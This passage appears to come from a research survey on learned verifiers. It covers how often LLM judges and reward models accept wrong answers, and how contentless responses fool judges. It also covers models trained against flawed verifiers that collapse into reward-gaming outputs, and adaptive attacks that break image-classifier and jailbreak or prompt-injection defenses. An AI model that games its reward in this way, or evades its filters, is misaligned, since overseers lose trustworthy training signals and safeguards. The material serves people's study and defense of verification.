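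Experimenters can at least check whether an attacker learned anything. They can report its reward and fool rate during training, how far it moved from its starting point, and whether the same training succeeds against a verifier with a known flaw (a positive control). Kirchner and colleagues' attacks pass a version of this control, since the methods that failed against the larger verifiers after round 0 did find exploits in other verifiers. Those failures are therefore more informative than the stalled prover's failure in Kim and Lee's fourth round, although flaws may be harder to find in larger verifiers.

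## Error rates of judges and reward models in ordinary use, selection and training

Most learned verifiers never face a prover trained to deceive them, but selection and training still favor whatever the verifier scores highly, including wrong answers. An error rate from a single batch of answers is therefore a poor guide to how the verifier will do after 1,000 tries or 400 training steps.

### Error rates on ordinary answers

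A verifier's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi report both rates for two verifiers that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. One was a rule-based program that compares final answers with an answer key, and the other was a language model. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues measured three reward models, two on grade-school math and one on programming problems.

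| Verifier | Task | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Competition math | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | Competition math | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school math | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school math | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% |

Rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi find that language models tend to err by accepting wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Both its error rates depend on the cutoff that El Mansouri and colleagues applied to its scores. A lower cutoff would reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones.

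El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers in their test by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A solver's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these. The 2.0 percent corresponds to about 15 of 747 altered solutions, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1 to 3 percent.

A verifier's error rate also depends on whose answers it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same verifier, without an answer key, accepted 32 percent of wrong answers from weak solvers and 83 percent of those from strong ones. Strong solvers' mistakes are probably more plausible. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers that it or a model from its own family had written. With solvers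 from other families, this rate fell slightly.

### How many accepted answers are right

A user usually wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right. This depends on the solver too. Let π be the share of the solver's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b its false-acceptance rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

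If a solver is right 1 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 60 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones (close to AceMath-7B-RM's rates), then most accepted answers are wrong. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 60 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so only 60 of the 258 accepted answers, about 23 percent, are right.

| Solver's share of right answers | Accepted answers that are right (a = 60%, b = 2%) | Accepted answers that are right (a = 83.8%, b = 33.6%) |
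|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 77% | 22% |
| 50% | 97% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 96% |

The last column uses the rates of the language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues tested. Even this verifier looks reliable when the solver is right 90 percent of the time.

Lu and colleagues use the same quantity to predict the outcome when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the share in the formula. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the predicted improvements correlated more strongly with the actual ones as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

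However, when a solver retries on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the formula can greatly overstate the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the solver is right 99 percent of the time on half of the problems and 1 percent of the time on the other half. With the verifier that accepts 60 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones, 97 percent of the answers accepted in a single round are right, because nearly all of them belong to easy problems. If the solver retries until it has an accepted answer to every problem, half of the accepted answers belong to hard problems. Only 23 percent of those are right, so the overall figure drops to about 62 percent.

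The base rate also helps to interpret the main result of *Trust but Verify*, in which Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to the GPQA Diamond science questions. Haiku accepted an unrevised answer to 77 percent of the questions, and 84.2 percent of those answers were right. Answers to the remaining questions were right about 30 percentage points less often. Haiku therefore accepted wrong answers to about 12 percent of all questions and held back wrong answers to about 11 percent. Since it let through roughly half of the wrong answers, the 84.2 percent is high mainly because Sonnet was right most of the time.

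Zhang and colleagues found a false-acceptance rate of 14.9 percent with the same two models and questions. The instructions and the rules of the exchange probably explain much of the difference. If so, the error rate is a property of the whole procedure. On Humanity's Last Exam, *Trust but Verify* found that with weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than the others, or even less accurate.

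### Answers with no content

A simple static attack submits the same empty or meaningless response to every question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested ten such responses on five benchmarks. The judges were given the reference answer, so they only had to detect that the response contained no answer. Zhao and colleagues also measured the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses.

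| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average fool rate | Highest fool rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges differ by about three percentage points in ordinary accuracy, but their average fool rates range from 0.1 to 80.6 percent. A benchmark of ordinary responses contains few or no contentless responses, so a judge's tendency to accept them hardly affects its score. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

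An attacker who can test the responses on the judge first would use the most effective one, so the last column is closer to what that attacker could achieve. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks, and whether Claude 4 Sonnet or o1 is more robust depends on the benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet had an average fool rate of 0.7 percent on questions from many subjects and 28.2 percent on problems from a mathematics competition. For o1, the rate was 0.4 percent on the competition problems and 17.6 percent on grade-school math.

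Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an average fool rate of 12.6 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the 72-billion version. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the larger model's rate to 50.9 percent but raised the smaller one's to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, reduced the larger model's rate on grade-school math from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the same change reduced it only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

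Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 truncated responses, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data. They kept the ten test responses out of this data, so the judge learned something more general than a list of forbidden inputs. But they chose those ten responses before they built the judge, so its 0.1 percent fool rate applies only to a static attack.

### Picking the best of many answers

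Even a solver that is not trying to deceive anyone can produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, if it produces enough answers. Let p be the chance that the verifier accepts one wrong sample. It rejects that sample with probability 1 − p, and it rejects n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001, this is 0.1 percent with one sample, 9.5 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000.

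The formula applies to a single problem. If p varies between problems, using its average overstates the share of problems on which the verifier accepts a wrong sample. A verifier with p = 0.1 on 1 percent of problems and p = 0 on the rest also has an average of 0.001, but after 1,000 samples it has accepted a wrong answer on only about 1 percent of problems. Errors spread over all problems are therefore more harmful when a verifier checks many samples per problem, though concentrated errors are worse when it checks the same answer repeatedly.

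In best-of-n selection, the solver writes n answers, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A wrong answer does harm only if it outscores every right one. As n grows, the winner comes from an ever smaller range at the top of the scale, and the verifier's accuracy elsewhere stops mattering. Suppose the solver is right 10 percent of the time. If right answers are 20 times as likely as wrong ones to score in a certain high range, a winner from that range is right about 69 percent of the time. If wrong answers are ten times as likely as right ones to score in an even higher range, a winner from there is right about 1 percent of the time, which is worse than picking an answer at random. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result to the same effect. It implies that tests with few samples cannot predict how well selection will work with many.

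M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyze a case in which selection can only help. True reward G and verifier score P both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then G equals ρP plus noise that has nothing to do with P. Picking the highest P does not favor high or low noise, so the expected true reward of the winner is

ρ × (expected highest score among n).

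The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's true reward is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and this reward keeps rising slowly as n grows. In this model, an imperfect verifier wastes samples but never makes the result worse. The true reward can fall as n grows only if the verifier systematically overrates some kind of answer.

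M and Karmakar produced such a decline in an experiment with very small programs. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden target program made of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding 1 or doubling. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight input-output examples that it reproduced. The learned verifier predicted this reward without running the candidate, based on its length and how often each operation and each pair of neighboring operations appeared. It had been fitted to 1,000 programs with known rewards. For comparison, an execution-based check ran every candidate.

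With a single candidate, the average true reward was 0.079. When the execution-based check selected the winner, the average rose steadily with more candidates, reaching 0.831 at 2,048. When the learned verifier selected the winner, the winner's score kept rising, but its true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 by 2,048, little better than picking at random.

The decline did not appear in a larger version of the experiment, with about 10 billion possible programs. With a similarly simple verifier, true reward peaked at 0.191 with 256 candidates and was 0.184 with 4,096, a difference well within chance. With a stronger verifier, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.77 with true reward, true reward kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. M and Karmakar report that they had predicted a fall for the simple verifier before the experiment and were wrong. How soon selection stops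 helping, and whether it does harm, evidently depends on the verifier and the task.

M and Karmakar also had language models judge real code without running it. For each problem, they took 32 ordinary samples and found the one that the weaker judge, Haiku 4.5, overrated most. On 13 percent of the problems where samples differed in quality, the judge gave some program a score of at least 0.8 when its true reward was at most 0.2. They conclude that selection is a greater danger than deliberate deception, since a model instructed to write subtly wrong code failed to mislead the judge. The comparison is weak because they used the true rewards to find the overrated programs, and a system that picks the best of n samples doesn't have those rewards. The instructed model's code was also mostly right, so the judge had little deception to detect.

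### A measure of soundness under selection

M and Karmakar propose a measure called Soundness-under-Pressure, or Snd@N:

Snd@N = (expected true reward of the verifier's choice among N) / (expected true reward of the best of the N).

In the first program experiment, the measure fell from 1.00 with one candidate to 0.64 with 16, 0.31 with 512 and 0.13 with 2,048. Measuring a verifier over a range of N, the number of candidates, shows the effect of selection, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

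Snd@N measures the share of the available reward that the verifier's choice earns. Despite its name, it is not a soundness error or any other error rate, because it involves no accepted or rejected claims and partly correct programs contribute to it. A value of 0.13 means that the verifier's choice earned 13 percent of the available reward. Picking at random would have earned 0.079 out of 0.831, or nearly 10 percent. With only one candidate to choose from, every verifier scores 1, even one that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

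Snd@N can also fall while results improve. For the stronger verifier in the larger experiment, it dropped from 0.94 to 0.59 while the true reward of the verifier's choices increased more than sixfold, because the best available candidate improved even faster. A high value does not show that the verifier is sound. The hypothetical verifier that accepts one false proof in a million would score close to 1 with any solver that almost never writes that proof. The execution-based check scores 1 by definition, since true reward is defined as the check's result, so a program that reproduces all eight examples but fails on a ninth input counts as perfect.

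### Training against a learned verifier

Training, unlike selection, changes the solver. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier overrates some kind of wrong answer, the model will write it more often, and the chance p in the formula above will grow. Reward overoptimization occurs when the verifier's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stagnates or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to measure it systematically, in 2022. In M and Karmakar's summary, optimizing against a fixed reward model steadily raised its score, while true reward rose at first and then fell.

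M and Karmakar observed the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write short Python programs. They compared four sources of reward over 400 training steps. The first was a simple reward model fitted to 1,600 program runs and then frozen. The second and third started with the same reward model but refitted it every 25 steps to new labels for a tenth of the recent programs. These labels came from a language-model judge in one case and from tests in the other. The fourth used the tests directly as the reward.

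| Source of reward | Verifier's score at the end | True reward at the end | Highest true reward along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted to a language model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The model trained against the frozen reward model ended up writing useless programs of about 17 tokens that the reward model scored highly. M and Karmakar chose a weak reward model to make the effect visible at small scale, and ran each version once. The frozen reward model's flaws explain most of the gap between 0.063 and 0.460, since the versions differed only in their source of reward. They explain only part of the decline in true reward from its peak, because true reward also fell when the tests supplied the reward.

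Stronger verifiers have failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues discovered the contentless responses when a training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26 percent of the trained model's outputs had become the same short, contentless phrase. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* finds that model-based verifiers are much more accurate than rule-based ones in static tests of mathematical answers, but that models trained against them exploit their errors.

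A simple condition determines when reward and correctness part ways. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p now be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are right is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 60 percent while q rises from 10 to 30 percent, reward goes up but right answers fall from 45 to 42 percent. In terms of rates of change, correctness falls when

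p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Moya and colleagues show that growth in q can cause further growth, because wrong answers contribute more to the next update when they make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

They also prove that the training record cannot show whether the accepted answers are right. The record contains the problems, the model's answers and the verifier's verdicts, all of which would be the same either way. A monitoring program that uses only this record therefore cannot guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also losing right answers, so someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means. Anyone who knows what a solution looks like could see at a glance that something was wrong with Zhao and colleagues' collapsed model, which wrote fewer than 30 tokens per answer, but subtler errors require more careful checks.

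### When a noisy verifier still improves the model

Models often learn well from verifiers with high error rates. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct.

The explanation is that random errors cancel out. A right answer earns a reward with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, so on average a right answer earns

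J = a − b

more. As long as J is positive, updates favor right answers. With 40 percent of rewards reversed, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so J is 0.2. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when noise merely slows learning and when it reverses it. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the analysis, the model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts without direction when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

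In this analysis, noise slows training but doesn't change the final result, so longer training should make up for it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on two small models and found that the gap in accuracy persisted despite much more computation. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when the training method penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, as many methods do. In their experiment with artificial noise, a model reached 74.3 percent on grade-school math with correct rewards, 69.4 percent at J = 0.7 and 48.4 percent at J = 0.1.

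El Mansouri and colleagues correct for the noise by replacing each reward r with (r − b)/J. This recovered part of the loss, and with real reward models it raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points. The simpler of their two training methods compares each answer with the average for its problem, so subtracting b has no effect and the correction only multiplies every comparison by 1/J. This strengthens a weak signal but never changes which answers the verifier scores higher, so it cannot stop a model from exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

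J did not predict which real reward model would train better. Based on the error rates in the first table, J is 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.46 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, but a small Llama model trained without the correction reached 52.5 percent with the first and 64.0 percent with the second. A small Qwen model also did slightly better with the second. The error rates came from artificially altered solutions and may not hold for the answers these models wrote. False rejections may also do more harm than J implies. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that they hurt faster than false acceptances do, but Gupta and Joshi report the opposite from a code experiment that held J fixed.

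The more serious limitation is that J averages over all wrong answers. Consider a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, including every instance of one contentless response. At the start of training J is 0.85, and theory predicts fast learning. But the contentless response is always rewarded, while a right answer is rewarded only 90 percent of the time, so training can favor the contentless response from the first step. As that response comes to make up most of the wrong answers, b rises toward 1 and J eventually becomes negative.

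Whether this happens depends on whether the model finds the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled tests in which researchers planted flaws in a verifier for arithmetic problems. One flaw reduced the share of problems the model solved from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, and another left it at 64.3 percent. The model did not learn to exploit a third, which gave a reward only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model triggered the flaw before training and how much more reward it earned by doing so.

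Some real flaws also remain harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies test suites that accept the same wrong programs every time, whereas most theories assume random noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, these flaws raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the model did not come to exploit them more over 800 steps. A repeatable error is therefore dangerous mainly when the model can find it easily and gain reward from it on many problems.

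A verifier's accuracy before training only roughly predicts how training will turn out. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made the model worse than it was at the start, and judges with at least 92 percent improved it. But a training run by Zhao and colleagues collapsed even though its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 94.3 percent on VerifyBench.

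## What re-testing showed about published robustness claims

Developers usually measure the fool rate of their own verifier, using attacks they chose. Other researchers can check the figure by attacking the same system. The longest record of such re-tests concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "truck" or "airplane". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier put it in the wrong class. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against adversarial examples, and later attacks broke many of them.

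### Accuracy under attack

A paper on a defense states a limit ε on how much the attacker may change an image. Many papers limit the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other papers limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

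Testers then report the accuracy under attack: the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the limit. Write R(ε) for the share of images on which no permitted change at all causes an error, and R_A(ε) for the accuracy measured with attack A. Then

R_A(ε) − R(ε) = share of images with an adversarial example that A failed to find.

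The accuracy measured against an attack A is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy, just as a fool rate is a lower limit on the soundness error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the measured and true accuracy a model's "obscurity" to the attack. A developer can raise the measured accuracy by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for A to find, and readers cannot tell which from the measured accuracy alone.

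The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It uses the classifier's weights to compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image most increase the classifier's loss (a measure of its error). It then takes a step in that direction, moves the image back inside the limit if the step went too far, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times.

### Six re-tests and how they chose their targets

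*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked detectors, which are meant to recognize and reject altered images and are therefore learned verifiers for the claim that an image is natural. Uesato and colleagues (2018) re-tested several prominent defenses, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defenses at one major conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked defenses, most of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran one fixed set of attacks on dozens of models. The most recent re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attacked defenses meant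 to stop users or outside text from turning a language model against its instructions.

| Re-test | Targets | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | The first seven papers that proposed detectors | All 10 evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defenses | Every defense at the conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access, except those with proofs | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
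| Uesato and colleagues | 5 defenses | Strong examples of different approaches | Accuracy under attack fell to 10% or less for 4 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defenses | Conference papers, at most one for each idea | All 13 circumvented |
| Croce and Hein | 49 models without randomness | Conference papers whose models or code they could obtain | 13 lost more than 10 percentage points, 8 of them more than 30 |
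| Nasr and colleagues | 12 language-model defenses | A range of techniques | Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most |

These results do not give a failure rate for published defenses, because most of the researchers chose which defenses to attack. Uesato and colleagues suspected in advance that four of the five defenses they tested would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses for variety, though they reported on every one they initially selected. Athalye and colleagues' sample comes closest to a complete count, but it covers only one conference. Some defenses also appear in several re-tests, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Researchers who attack a defense without success also have less reason to publish.

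The results also reflect different standards. When Tramèr and colleagues call a defense circumvented, they mean that its accuracy fell well below the published figure. The typical model in Croce and Hein's sample lost only about 4 percentage points. But Croce and Hein did not adapt their attacks to any particular defense, so tailored attacks might have lowered accuracy further.

### Attacks that ignore the defense

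Many of the original tests used static attacks, whose designers did not know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner measured how much this matters by varying what attackers knew. Some did not know that a detector existed, others knew how it was trained but did not have its weights, and the strongest had full access.

One detector recognized 99 percent of the altered images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, the rate fell to 81 percent, and the detector also rejected 28 percent of natural images. An attacker with full access evaded it completely, with changes too small to see. Another detector caught 98.5 percent of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker with full access succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed without the detector.

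A detector can also score well on a static test by relying on a quirk of the test data. In the standard handwritten-digit dataset, the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The usual attacks change them slightly, and one detector relied on this difference. It failed on color photographs, which have no such border. On the digits, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it.

Developers often tested defenses with transfer attacks, in which the attacker creates adversarial examples for one classifier and tries them on another. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a defense that cleans each image with a neural network before classifying it. The defense had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they faced. Its accuracy was 75 percent on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, but fell to zero when Uesato and colleagues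 attacked the cleaner and the classifier as one network.

Readers can detect this cause of overstatement by checking in the attack's description whether the attacker optimized against the complete defended system. Adding more defenses does not remove the need for such a test. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that a combination of weak defenses gave hardly more protection than its individual parts once the attacker targeted the combination.

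According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without tailoring it to their own.

One such defense adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change too much. Its developers tested it with an attack that took the noise into account, and the defense still detected most of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class, which made the altered images easy to detect. They instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defense detected only 10 to 17 percent of these images, depending on its settings. When they also optimized the images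 to resist the noise, the defense detected none.

### Gradients that mislead the attack

Seven of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined got their good results because their gradients pointed the attack in a useless direction. A defense can cause this by including an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. It may also make random choices, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may pass the image through a very long series of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

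Thermometer encoding is an example of the rounding problem. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attack has no gradient to follow. The developers combined this encoding with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier using the real encoding to compute its predictions and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 30 percent, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

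Randomization also only delayed attackers. One defense resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its developers dismissed an attack that accounted for many such choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random choices, and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

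They list five signs of misleading gradients:

- An attack with a single step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- The attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random changes produce adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A higher limit on the changes does not make the attack more successful.

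Each of these outcomes would be very surprising if the gradient attack were working properly. The original results for thermometer encoding already included one, since adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while the developers' own attack, with full access to the model, had left it at 80 percent.

A defense that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients. For this reason, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize treating the five signs as a sufficient test. A more direct check is to run an attack that does not use the model's gradients. Uesato and colleagues did this by comparing the classifier's scores for pairs of slightly different images to estimate the best direction in which to change an image. They reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense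 that moves each image toward more typical pixel values, from 75 to about 10 percent. Athalye and colleagues used an independent method, approximating the defense's gradient, and reduced its accuracy to 9 percent.

### Too few steps and unsuitable losses

An attack can also fail because the tester stopped it too early. In that case, accuracy keeps falling when the tester adds steps or restarts the attack from new random points. Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts alone can often lower accuracy by 10 percent or more.

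Running an attack for more steps does not always help. K-winners-take-all, one of the defenses Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the network's scores jump erratically. The developers had attacked the defense with 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0 percent accuracy for the version with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues used 400 steps, the attack still made no steady progress. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at every step, and 100 steps were enough to reduce the accuracy to 0.16 percent.

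A model's measured accuracy under attack can stop falling before it reaches its minimum. Croce and Hein found that accuracy under projected gradient descent with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps, at a value that a better attack can reduce further. Their version of the attack starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and then continues from the best image found so far.

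The loss that the attack tries to increase matters as much as the search method. The usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the gradient of this loss is proportional to

1 − p = 1 / (1 + eᵈ).

For d = 5, 1 − p is about 0.0067. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, every verdict stays the same, but d becomes 500 and 1 − p drops to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack makes no progress and the classifier appears robust.

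A tester can detect whether an attack is sensitive to the scale of a model's scores by dividing the scores by a constant and repeating the attack. The division changes no verdicts, so any change in the accuracy under attack is due to a fault in the attack. Croce and Hein designed a loss that rescaling does not affect. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under their attack was 89.48 percent with the usual loss and zero with the new one.

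An attack can also optimize the wrong loss. Carlini and Wagner first attacked one detector with a loss that had worked against several others, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. They rewrote the loss and succeeded 98 percent of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, their adaptive test would have made the detector look far stronger than it was. In such cases the loss may increase without producing more errors, which a tester can see by tracking both.

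Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two versions of their own attack with two attacks of other kinds, and counts a success whenever any of the four fools the classifier. Three of the four did badly on some models, trailing the best attack by as much as 59 to 89 percentage points, while the fourth never trailed by more than 12.

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. It reduced the reported accuracy of a model with k-winners-take-all from 52.4 to 18.5 percent, while the tailored attack reduced accuracy on a similar model to 0.16 percent. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and observe that developers could follow published guidelines, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), and still overstate the robustness of their models.

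### Defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Most of the defenses' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, generally after testing against a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose attack given little computing power.

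Two of the twelve defenses had attack success rates of only 1 and 2 percent on a static benchmark, but adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Four of the defenses were filters, trained models that accept or reject a text and are therefore learned verifiers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the filters and 71 percent of the time against the fourth.

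Nasr and colleagues did not limit attackers to the computing power a casual attacker might have, and they held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In a direct comparison on some of the defenses, an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, while the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken by humans if any participant succeeded, so a single person would have broken fewer. The combined human result is still the relevant one for a public service that thousands of people can attack.

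The rates cannot be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. They do show that near-zero rates in static tests were weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against adaptive attackers. Carlini and Wagner had demonstrated the same problem with image detectors eight years earlier.

### Adversarial training

One approach repeatedly came close to its published figures. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The goal is to find the weights that minimize

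average over training images of (the highest loss that any permitted change can cause).

Nobody can compute the highest loss exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent.

The best-known version of adversarial training, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, had a published accuracy of about 47 percent under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this figure. Uesato and colleagues tried an attack that does not use gradients, in case the network's gradients were concealing its weaknesses, but it fooled the classifier on only 0.2 percent of images where the gradient attack had failed. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy from 47.04 to 44.04 percent.

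The developers' estimate was therefore nearly right, but the classifier is far from robust, since a permitted change leads to an error on more than half of the test images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, which was trained with additional data, kept 59.53 percent accuracy at the same limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since used AutoAttack to track progress. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by 2022 and listed the best known accuracy estimate for each alongside AutoAttack's result.

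Adversarial training works only as well as the attack it uses. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all both made it less effective because their misleading gradients produced weak adversarial examples for the classifier to train on. Training a verifier against a prover that has learned little can cause the same problem. Athalye and colleagues also point out that training against one kind of change to the input gives only limited protection against others.

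Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a model trained on handwritten digits whose accuracy under attack had a proved lower limit of 93.32 percent. They measured an accuracy of 93.96 percent, so even the best possible attack could lower that figure by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### Randomized smoothing

Such proofs are usually infeasible for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analyzing the network by turning any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. Given an image, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

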